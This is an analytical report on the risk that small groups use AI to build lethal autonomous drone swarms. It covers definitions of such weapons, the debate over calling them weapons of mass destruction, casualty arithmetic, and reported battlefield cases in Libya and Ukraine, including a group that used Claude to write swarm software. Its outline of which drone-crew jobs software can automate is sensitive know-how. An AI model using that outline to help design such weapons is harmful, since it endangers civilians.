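# The risk that small groups misuse AI to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction

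## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI could let a small group, without a state's resources, build enough weapons that find and kill people on their own to carry out mass killing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a recent case of the kind of activity they have in mind in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A small team, probably freelancers based in Russia, had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the swarm to choose targets, including people, and strike without a human decision. The team claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic banned the team's accounts.

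The case is evidence about the engineering, which is only part of the claim. Anthropic described tests in simulation and on development hardware, and the missions the team planned were along the front in Ukraine, so the team was apparently working on a weapon for an existing war. A small group would need much more than that to carry out a mass killing, and most of the disagreement is about how much more.

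### The terms

In this debate, a small group is a non-state cell, sect, gang or freelance team of a few to a few hundred people with no state's industry behind it. The last condition matters most. A militia that receives finished missiles from a friendly government relies on that government's factories, even if it has few members, so its successes are poor evidence of what a small group could do alone.

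A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who has campaigned for a ban since 2013, compares such a weapon to a chess program. People write and start the program, but it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and chooses its own moves there. Russell (2022) explains that the weapon is autonomous because its choice depends on what its camera sees, which the operator cannot know at launch. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a person watches the video and decides when to strike. Neither is a pre-programmed weapon, such as a missile that flies to coordinates its crew has entered, because a person chose the target before launch. Russell also leaves out antimissile systems, which select their own targets,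 because those targets are missiles.

Diplomats have argued over the same boundary for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Their forum is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and that it included a characterisation of these weapons.

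Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record some understandings that matter for improvised weapons. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for; the group had considered wording based on purpose but did not adopt it. A converted civilian drone would therefore seem to count. A weapon also counts if people give it a class of targets and it finds the individual targets itself, but not if the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves. This draws the line between autonomous and pre-programmed weapons roughly where Russell does. None of this is binding yet. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to two more years of work on an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

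A drone swarm is a set of drones that exchange information and coordinate towards a shared aim. Russell mentions displays of more than 3,000 quadcopters at corporate events. Such a display is not a swarm if each aircraft only follows a path computed in advance. Swarming is also separate from autonomy in killing. A swarm might coordinate its own flight but still wait for a person to approve each attack, while a single drone might find and attack targets without approval.

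The claim involves AI in two ways. One is the software on the weapon that perceives and selects targets. This software need not be very advanced; Russell notes that by 2015 the algorithms on self-driving cars could already track people in video. The other is a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time), which people use to help design the weapon and write its software. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools and sources available to them.

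Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues objectives its developers and users did not intend. An autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its owner wanted dead is a case of misuse, and its AI need not be misaligned. People confuse the two. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said a very senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons carried no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell's worry had always been what people would do with the weapons.

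Analysts dispute whether drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction. The term usually covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but some define it by the number of deaths instead. This report uses biological and cyber weapons only as comparisons for the risk from drones, because a pathogen can spread by itself and malicious code takes almost no effort to copy, whereas someone has to build every drone and get it to a victim. Anthropic also treats cyber operations, biological misuse and conventional weapons development as separate areas of harm, and it puts the Russian drone swarm under conventional weapons.

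### Where the worry came from

The worry predates today's AI models. When Human Rights Watch asked Russell in 2013 to support a campaign against "killer robots", it was concerned about accidents, such as a machine mistaking a child with a toy gun for a fighter. Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic mistake. At the CCW meeting in Geneva in 2015, he argued instead that because autonomous weapons don't need individual human supervision, whoever owns a great many can launch them all at once. He expected this to lead eventually to weapons of mass destruction that are cheap, selective and scalable. An open letter calling for a ban followed in July 2015, signed by 4,667 AI researchers. Russell wrote a one-page outline for a film because, he told Crowder, officials and journalists still did not grasp the risk.

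*Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. It was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, presented the film as a warning about targeted assassinations and terrorist attacks. In one storyline, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills, and pitches it for selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers strike the US Congress and university students in several countries. Every drone on screen is computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

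The audience was large for an arms-control film. In early December 2017 Crowder wrote that it had hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube. By 22 December the count had passed 2 million, according to *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In that article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, dismissed the film as science fiction. Four years later the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) put the count at over 70 million. This is the institute's own figure, given in a press release without a breakdown.

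The film's plot differs slightly from the claim about small groups, because in the film a company produces the drones and attackers then get hold of them. Scharre summarised the premise similarly, with militaries building the weapons and terrorists eventually using them. A small group without such a supplier would have to manufacture the weapons itself, but frontier models would help it mostly with the software. Russell guessed in 2017 that putting the software together would take "a good team of PhD students and post docs". The newer worry is that an AI model could do much of that team's work for a small group.

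### A chain of conditions

Scharre criticised the film by listing four assumptions it makes. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints them: governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". One can dispute his ratings, but listing assumptions is a good method, and it also works for a group that builds its own weapons. For such a group to kill on a mass scale, all of the following have to hold.

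- It wants mass killing. This is a stronger condition than being violent, since a group may want one particular person dead, or publicity, or ransom.
- It can design the weapon, including software that finds people and picks among them. A frontier model would help most directly here.
- It can make the weapon in quantity. Russell's own view is that a group with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy becomes necessary only when the number climbs to tens of thousands.
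- It stays undetected while it recruits, buys, builds and tests. The Russian freelancers did not manage this, at least with Anthropic, whose investigators found them through their use of Claude.
- Its weapons reach the victims, which means getting them to the right place and having them work there, outside the conditions of a test.
- Enough of them get past whatever defences the victims have.

Each condition has a probability given that the earlier ones already hold, and the probability of the whole is the product of these:

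P(mass killing) = P(wants it) × P(designs it | wants it) × P(makes enough | wants and designs it) × … × P(gets past defences | everything before)

Suppose, for illustration, that a group that wants mass killing has an even chance at each of the five remaining steps. Multiplying those chances gives an overall chance of success of 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If production in quantity became so hard that only one such group in a hundred managed it, the overall chance would fall to 1 in 1,600. Even if the other four steps were certain, it could not exceed 1 in 100, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. So one strong barrier at any step can keep the whole risk low. Russell, who takes the danger far more seriously than Scharre does, reasons in a similar way about treaties. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are not hard to make, but that the convention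 against them has worked because it keeps large quantities off the market.

Each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps succeeded. A group that has already designed and produced thousands of weapons has shown unusual skill, money and discipline, so it probably has a better chance than an average group of evading the police, and an estimate that multiplies the averages will be too low. Splitting the scenario into many small steps can also make the estimate too low, since almost anything looks improbable after fifteen multiplications. AI may also change several factors at once, because a model that helps with software can also help with purchasing and planning. This affects barriers of missing expertise more than barriers of physical work.

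The risk also depends on how many groups try. If a hundred groups made independent attempts at odds of 1 in 32, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96 per cent. At odds of 1 in 1,600 it would be about 6 per cent, which is much lower but still alarming for an event of this kind. Real attempts would not be independent, because whatever helped one group past the hardest step, such as a new tool, would probably help others past it too.

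The conditions also depend on each other, because the later steps can partly succeed. If defenders stop nine drones in ten, the attackers need ten times as many to do the same harm, which makes it harder to manufacture the drones and to keep the much larger operation secret.

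## Whether autonomous drones can kill on a mass scale

A small group that completed every earlier step would still need weapons that could kill a great many people. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, argued that one kind of drone swarm could do this and belongs in the same category as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Russell made a different argument for a similar conclusion in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. Both arguments depend on very large numbers of weapons.

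### What counts as mass destruction

According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), a UN commission resolved in 1948 that the term "weapons of mass destruction" should cover atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these. Drones are not on the list, so they would qualify only under the last clause.

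Governments have not kept to this wording. Kallenborn cites a review by Seth Carus that found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Most list types of weapon, set a level of harm, or do both.

A list is easy to apply, and it excludes drones that carry ordinary munitions, however many people they kill. But without a reason why the listed weapons belong together, nobody can use the list to decide about a new one. A definition by number of deaths would include drones if there were enough of them, but it would also include any sufficiently large bomb and the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. Kallenborn points out that a handgun would meet the UN's wording if a weapon only had to match the biological toxin that an assassin used to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov.

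Some writers look instead at whether a weapon can spare civilians. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that an air force can aim conventional bombs at soldiers, even if it often chooses not to, whereas a weapon of mass destruction is by definition indiscriminate. Wind can carry gas into nearby towns, and an epidemic can spread from soldiers to civilians. By this criterion, a drone weapon precise enough to kill 10,000 chosen people and nobody else would not be a weapon of mass destruction, though most people would surely call the result mass killing.

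The choice of definition has some legal consequences. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states to place weapons of mass destruction on the seabed or in space but don't define them, so states that accepted the label for drone swarms could not station them there. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 matters more for terrorism, which those treaties hardly affect, because it requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state groups. But the resolution deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so relabelling drones would probably not be enough to bring them under it. Kallenborn thinks the UN may need to update it first.

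The political consequences of classifying drones as weapons of mass destruction are harder to judge. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 per cent of respondents thought the United States should get involved militarily in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people, and to 70 per cent if it lost control of them. He takes this as evidence that the category affects decisions about war. But the pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, so the results don't show whether the public would feel the same about drones once officials had put them in the same category.

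### Kallenborn's three tests

No definition settles whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, so Kallenborn asks why officials treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from other weapons. He finds three reasons: they can do far more harm, people have moral objections to them, and they injure in unusual ways. He then considers whether each reason applies to drone swarms.

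He argues that a large enough swarm can exceed any casualty threshold. He thinks the main limit on swarm size is software, because drones have more information to exchange as their number grows. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he illustrated the trend toward larger numbers with the chipmaker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

Those flights are weak evidence if they were only preprogrammed displays, as Kallenborn says the 2018 Winter Olympics flight was. The largest American military test he describes involved 103 unarmed drones. He also had no true swarm attack from which to estimate deaths, so the scaling claim is an inference about what a very large swarm would do. The nearest case was in January 2018, when 13 crude drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. A rebel group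 said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth about $400 million, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of this.

On the moral test, autonomous swarms differ from swarms whose targets a person approves. Kallenborn sees no moral difference between the latter and any other long-range munition. A swarm that moves and picks targets by itself has to tell a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake, perhaps through rain or smoke. Even correct identification may not show whether someone is a legitimate target, because the farmer may own a rifle and the soldier may be too badly wounded to fight. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (Kallenborn, 2020) adds a danger specific to swarms, which is that one drone may mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and pass the mistake on to the others.

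The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagrees, at least about the long run. He argues that a robot can risk holding its fire because it is expendable, and that it won't act out of panic or revenge. Kallenborn accepts that future machines might discriminate well, but answers that some of these advantages matter only once a machine has something close to human judgement. He also accepts that the setting matters, since warships on the open sea are easier to recognise than fighters in a city.

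Swarms do not meet the remaining criterion because they injure people with conventional munitions. They leave no contagion or fallout, so defenders don't need vaccines or protective suits against them.

Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, because of the harm they could do and their inability to spare civilians, but that drone swarms in general are not. Whether a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction therefore depends partly on its software, which an inspector cannot see from the outside.

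Kallenborn calls drone swarms weapons of mass destruction partly because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. This moral test measures whether an army could use the weapon lawfully, so it is a strange one to apply to terrorists. A group that wants to kill civilians does not need to make that distinction. Kallenborn also warns that states might use autonomous swarms for genocide, because a machine may be able to recognize visible markers of ethnicity. That warning is compatible with calling the swarms indiscriminate only if software can sort people crudely by appearance but cannot work out who is a combatant, which seems plausible. Russell worries about selection too, including weapons that hunt individuals by their face or gait, so some of the worst uses either of them describes depend on the weapons' ability to tell people apart.

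### What swarms would be good for

Kallenborn asks how well drone swarms would serve each of the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted weapons of mass destruction. He considers how much harm swarms can do, what defences exist against them, how well they can hide and how long they can keep operating.

He rates drone swarms highly for causing mass casualties, especially among unprotected people. He expects them to be poor deterrents because a deterrent must be reliable enough for the other side to believe the threat, and there are many ways to stop a drone but very few to stop a nuclear missile. He thinks most states would avoid using swarms for assassinations, since a large swarm is loud and easy to see, and any drone the defenders bring down may reveal who sent it. A single drone would be stealthier, though terrorists who want attention might not mind being noticed. He thinks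 the value of swarms for keeping an enemy out of an area would depend on the situation, particularly on battery life and weather.

Kallenborn expected that only states with advanced militaries would build sophisticated drone swarms in the near term, though he thought non-state groups might build basic ones in the longer term. His study therefore gives less support to the claim about small groups than its title suggests.

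Writers who adopt the label can overlook these qualifications. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a handbook chapter on AI governance, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) wrote that there is a "strong case" for counting such swarms as weapons of mass destruction. They inferred that the swarms would pose all the threats that other such weapons do, including terrorism and catastrophic war between major powers. That doesn't follow, because Kallenborn put autonomous swarms in the category while finding that they share only some of its members' properties. Whittlestone and Clarke also describe swarms as harder to detect than most other weapons of mass destruction, while Kallenborn calls them far less stealthy. The two descriptions may refer to different stages of an attack, since small drones could be easy to overlook in a crate in transit but very hard to miss in the air.

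### One person, many weapons

The scaling argument depends on the weapons being autonomous. Otherwise it would apply equally to rifles, since ten thousand rifles could also cause mass casualties, yet nobody calls the rifle a weapon of mass destruction. Unlike rifles, autonomous weapons don't need people to fire them, which is why Russell thinks even a small terrorist group could launch a very large number of them.

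The need for people still limits drone warfare. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it flies a preprogrammed path. At that rate, an attack with 1,000 drones at once could require 6,000 people, and a small group has a few hundred at most. Swarming software has only begun to reduce the number of people needed per drone. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

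States can get round the limit by recruiting more people. In the war in Ukraine, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, drones cause up to 90 per cent of the tens of thousands of casualties that Russia suffers each month, and people fly many of those drones by remote control. This is good evidence that small drones can kill and wound on a very large scale, but poor evidence about what small groups could do, because two states supply the drones and the crews. A crew can also do enormous damage by flying one drone after another for months. Terrorists may have only minutes or hours before the police arrive, so they would need to launch most of their weapons at about the same time, which is where autonomy would help them most.

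Autonomy would remove the need for pilots, but some of those six people do maintenance. Someone would still have to acquire, assemble, charge and check each weapon, and that work grows with the number of weapons. Russell's argument shows that the need for pilots doesn't have to limit the size of an attack, but it leaves open whether a group could obtain 10,000 weapons.

Russell thinks autonomy adds little to a small attack, because drones might raise the casualties in an atrocity from tens to hundreds whether or not they have pilots. He makes an exception for assassination, since a weapon without a radio link is harder to jam or trace. He sees the "real threat" as swarms large enough to cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions.

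Russell supports the larger figures by arguing that drones will shrink. In 2022 a fully autonomous drone had to be about half a metre across to carry its computer and power supply. He expected specialised chips to reduce this to a few centimetres, at which point a million weapons would fit in a standard shipping container. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. These storage calculations show that a huge arsenal might be easy to hide, but not that anyone can make a drone that small which flies far enough, finds a person and kills them. The second calculation also assumes a period of explosive technological progress, and with it an industrial base far beyond that of a small group today.

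### How many weapons a mass killing would take

A simple sum shows how much depends on quantity:

deaths = weapons launched × share that reach a person × share of those hits that kill

If 25 per cent of the weapons hit a person and 50 per cent of those hits killed, there would be one death for every eight weapons. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

| Weapons launched | People hit | Deaths |
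|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 125 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

On these values, it takes 8,000 weapons to kill 1,000 people, or eight per death. It takes 4,000 to cause 1,000 casualties, which include the wounded. Russell fears tens of thousands of casualties, a scale covered by the last row of the table.

The share of weapons that would reach someone and the share of hits that would kill are both open to dispute. But even if both were 100 per cent, a thousand deaths would take a thousand weapons. If only 5 per cent of weapons reached someone and half of those hits killed, the same number of deaths would take 40,000. Better engineering can reduce the number of weapons that a mass killing requires, but not below one per victim.

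That minimum exists because each weapon in the calculation attacks one person. A more powerful munition could kill several people at once, so fewer would be needed. But such an attack relies on explosive power, like an ordinary bombing, and gains little from choosing individual victims.

The calculation also keeps both shares constant, but they would change during any real attack. People would run indoors once they understood what was happening, so later weapons would find fewer of them. Several drones might also attack the same person, though coordination would make this less common. A large swarm might overwhelm a defence that could cope with a small one. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes swarms as a way to succeed through saturation rather than precision, but says the technology is not yet fully mature.

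With a few dozen weapons, a group could carry out an attack roughly as large as those terrorists already carry out with guns and bombs. Mass destruction would take thousands. Russell and his critic Paul Scharre seem to mostly agree about the technology. In a reply to Russell and his colleagues that CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because they expect different reactions from institutions. The open question is whether anyone who wants to use thousands of these weapons on civilians could get them, given how hard they are to make in quantity and how governments would respond.

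### Small attacks on chosen targets

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), published by the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, Brian Fishman thinks the discussion pays too much attention to scale. Fishman once directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations. He expects AI to help small groups mainly by letting them attack chosen targets from a distance, and thinks such attacks will probably happen within the next few years.

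Fishman argues that terrorism relies on fairly targeted violence having a political effect out of proportion to its size, and that many groups calibrate how much violence they use. Such a group gains little from having 10,000 weapons but a lot from being able to kill someone without sending a member to die or be arrested. It can also tolerate errors that would trouble an army, so cheap and freely available AI models may be good enough for it. Fishman compares such weapons to the AK-47, which changed the world without being a weapon of catastrophic scale.

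Fishman is describing the first row of the sum above. A single death would be enough for a group that wants to kill one politician, though not for a group that wants mass killing. I think he is right that assassination is the more likely danger, because it requires far fewer weapons and many more groups want to do it.

Fishman says AI creates a danger of mass killing as well as everyday misuse, and that governments should prepare for small groups gaining the ability to commit massive violence. A few groups have wanted to kill on that scale. Kallenborn mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that pursued chemical and biological weapons to cause mass death, and RISE, an American group that wanted to kill most of humanity with disease. Fishman discloses that he co-founded Cinder, which sells safety infrastructure to AI companies. That gives him a commercial reason to stress everyday misuse,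 but it doesn't weaken the argument about motives.

### Whether the label does harm

Others object to the label "weapon of mass destruction" itself, because it already covers weapons of very different power. The entry *weapon of mass destruction / WMD /conventional weapon*, on the history of the phrase, describes its writer's attempts to discourage the term while working on arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s. Nuclear weapons were so much more destructive than chemical or biological ones that grouping them seemed likely to produce bad policy. Critics often cite Iraq as well. They believe the phrase made chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones and helped to justify the 2003 invasion.

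Classing drones as weapons of mass destruction could further weaken the norm against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which depends on people seeing those weapons as exceptional. If the category also includes a weapon that many armies are developing, governments may come to treat the norm against the whole category as negotiable.

Kallenborn replies that the alternatives have the same fault. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is more precise, but it groups an acid attack by one person with a state's chemical arsenal, and it includes radiological weapons, which he thinks pose little risk of immediate harm. It also has no rule for adding new weapons, and he sees no reason to think people have stopped inventing terrible ones. On Iraq, he cites the Syria poll again. Support for intervention jumped when the question specifically mentioned chemical weapons, so he argues that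 the vaguer phrase cannot be what misled people. This answers the critics but weakens his own case for the label, because if the reputation of chemical weapons changes opinion by itself, calling drones weapons of mass destruction may not change it much.

Kallenborn argues that the controls on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have worked unusually well, and that drones might benefit from the same approach. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the treaties on those weapons. By contrast, he counts 32 states that stayed out of the treaty against landmines, including China, Russia and the United States. But this comparison may weaken his case, because many armies consider drones useful, as they do landmines. The great powers could well treat a ban on autonomous swarms as they treated the ban on mines, whatever the swarms are called.

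Kallenborn sees a version of this danger himself. If the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty applied to swarms, a state that wanted swarms in space or on the seabed might abandon the treaties altogether, which could lead to nuclear weapons there. He says states may have to accept the limits on swarms to avoid something worse. He also concedes that swarms are unlikely to match a weapon that can destroy a city, and groups them with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly the smallest nuclear ones.

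Any rule based on the label "weapon of mass destruction" would need a threshold, so that a single quadcopter isn't regulated like a nerve agent. Kallenborn suggests scoring swarms by the number of armed drones and the power of their munitions. He recognises that a state could respond to a ban on swarms of more than 1,000 drones by building one with 999, but he thinks the limit would still be worthwhile because it would make a swarm of 10,000 less likely. A small group that is still buying civilian drones has no armed swarm to score, so a rule that applies only once a swarm reaches the threshold would come too late to stop it.

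## What autonomy adds and how far it has come

To launch thousands of drones at once, a small group would need drones that fly and attack without a pilot for each one. That requires automating the several jobs a drone's crew does. Engineers have automated these jobs one at a time, some much more successfully than others.

### The jobs of a drone crew

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how a crew divides the work of a typical drone strike in Ukraine. Each drone has its own pilot. Someone else monitors the sensor feeds and watches for jamming, an engineer prepares the munition, and a commander decides whether to attack. Software can take over most of this work, but not the engineer's.

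Navigation means getting the drone to the right area. A pilot does this by watching video and steering, which takes training and a working radio link. Terrain, distance or jamming can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. A drone that navigates by itself needs neither the link nor a trained pilot.

Recognition means finding a target in the camera's video. The software detects an object, classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a building, and tracks it as it moves. Without such software, somebody has to watch the video from every drone, so human attention limits how many drones can search at once.

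The final approach is the last stretch of flight, once the target is known. A pilot has to keep a small, possibly moving target in view until impact, and losing the signal at that point usually wastes the drone. With machine guidance, the pilot picks the target and the software flies the rest of the way.

Coordination means deciding which drone attacks what, and in which order. When people do this, the work grows with the number of drones. Software that does it lets one person direct several drones.

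That leaves the decision to attack. Once software can do the other jobs, automating this one takes little engineering, because the designers only have to remove the step where the drone waits for approval. Nobody then needs to watch the drone. Armies have legal and practical reasons to keep a person in charge of this decision, but a group that intends to murder civilians does not.

People call a drone autonomous when it can do any one of these jobs, and sometimes when it can do none. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that the word often describes machines that only follow a preset program. The Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. So any report of an autonomous drone in combat needs to be checked for which jobs the software did.

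### Libya in 2020

The first widely reported case comes from the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, which delivered a UN panel's final report on Libya's civil war to the Security Council. The report describes a March 2020 offensive by forces of the UN-backed government against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, in which drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating convoys and soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. According to the report, its users had programmed it to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

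Several news outlets suggested that a machine might have hunted people on its own for the first time. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the panel's paragraphs with an article by James Vincent of The Verge that examines the gaps in the account. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do without a link to its operator, but not whether anyone had used it that way. The panel's use of "or" also leaves it unclear which weapon struck whom. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it even harder to attribute casualties to one system.

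It isn't even clear that the Kargu-2 hurt anyone. Vincent took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's paragraph those words directly follow a mention of Haftar's anti-aircraft missile systems and seem to refer to those systems. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that the drone researcher Ulrike Franke also questioned whether the weapon had caused any casualties. She thought the only new thing was the panel's use of the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

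The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet STM's own marketing had described onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people. Neither statement is strong evidence, because STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities in a brochure and to play them down after a UN report.

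Weapons that pick their own targets date back to at least the 1980s, when Israel developed the Harpy to circle an area for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. Kallenborn told Vincent that a child in the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar, but that software identifying people from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. He also said outsiders may never be able to establish what happened in Libya, because a Kargu-2 flying by itself looks exactly like one flown by a pilot. Whittlestone and Clarke wrote that autonomous weapons "may recently have been used" in combat, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

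### Machine guidance in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is better, especially for the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance during the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers could learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

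CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is cautious, since its ranges imply at least 3.5 times and perhaps as much as eight. But the figures come from people who build, buy and use the systems, and CSIS does not present them as results of a controlled trial. Ukrainian forces also expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not on an exact point. It is easy to believe that the software helps, because it removes two obvious causes of failure, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

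Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at about a million drones. This estimate covers intended purchases, so it doesn't show how many such drones reached the front.

People still decided on the attacks, so the guidance software did not make these drones lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and aerial drones and no infantry, but even then people steered the machines remotely.

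### Drones that chose their own targets

In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist, citing the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that Ukraine had gone further than this two years earlier. According to the summary of Sparkes's report in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

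Nobody could watch the test because the drones had no video feed or other link, so the company sent piloted drones afterwards to inspect the site, according to Niles in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. They found two bodies and a destroyed truck, but the area was heavily contested and other weapons could have been responsible. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. The same article mentions a Ukrainian ban on AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guided drones Ukraine was buying, so the official position is not strong evidence against the test either.

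If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the test used five drones for each death. It was apparently not repeated, and one trial is very weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. It does suggest that by 2024 a company could build a drone that searched for targets and attacked them by itself, at least if it did not have to be selective about what it attacked.

Russia's V2U drone is better evidence because Russia has used it repeatedly. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, the V2U is likely a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found enough computing power to run recognition software but no equipment that would let an operator control them. CSIS also cites battlefield observations of V2Us flying through jamming, selecting targets and moving in coordinated groups.

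Because the drone had no radio, nobody could steer it or call it off after launch. That doesn't show how it chose a target, since a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need a radio either. The claim about target selection therefore depends mostly on the battlefield observations. CSIS checked its findings with Ukrainian military personnel, who know the weapon well but are fighting the country that makes it. CSIS also reports that Russia kept developing the V2U's use in combat despite civilian casualties. The software could be making mistakes, Russia could care little about who is killed, or both.

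In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day and training the software as it went, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U was by then in regular use in combat, but it was still a very small part of the war. Fifty a day is about 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

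*Defining Autonomy*, which CSIS wrote a few months after its report on Russia, concluded that nobody had yet fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy, though Russia had come closest. The paper also described Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible if end-to-end autonomy means more than selecting and attacking a target. CSIS uses the term for a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how best to strike. A weapon with much less autonomy than that could still kill people whom no human had chosen as targets.

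### Coordination in small numbers

Drone swarms have developed more slowly. In March 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces were using software from the company Swarmer in combat. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, a person marks the target area and the drones decide among themselves when and how to attack. Swarmer told the Journal that the drones also decide the order of attack and adjust when a battery runs low.

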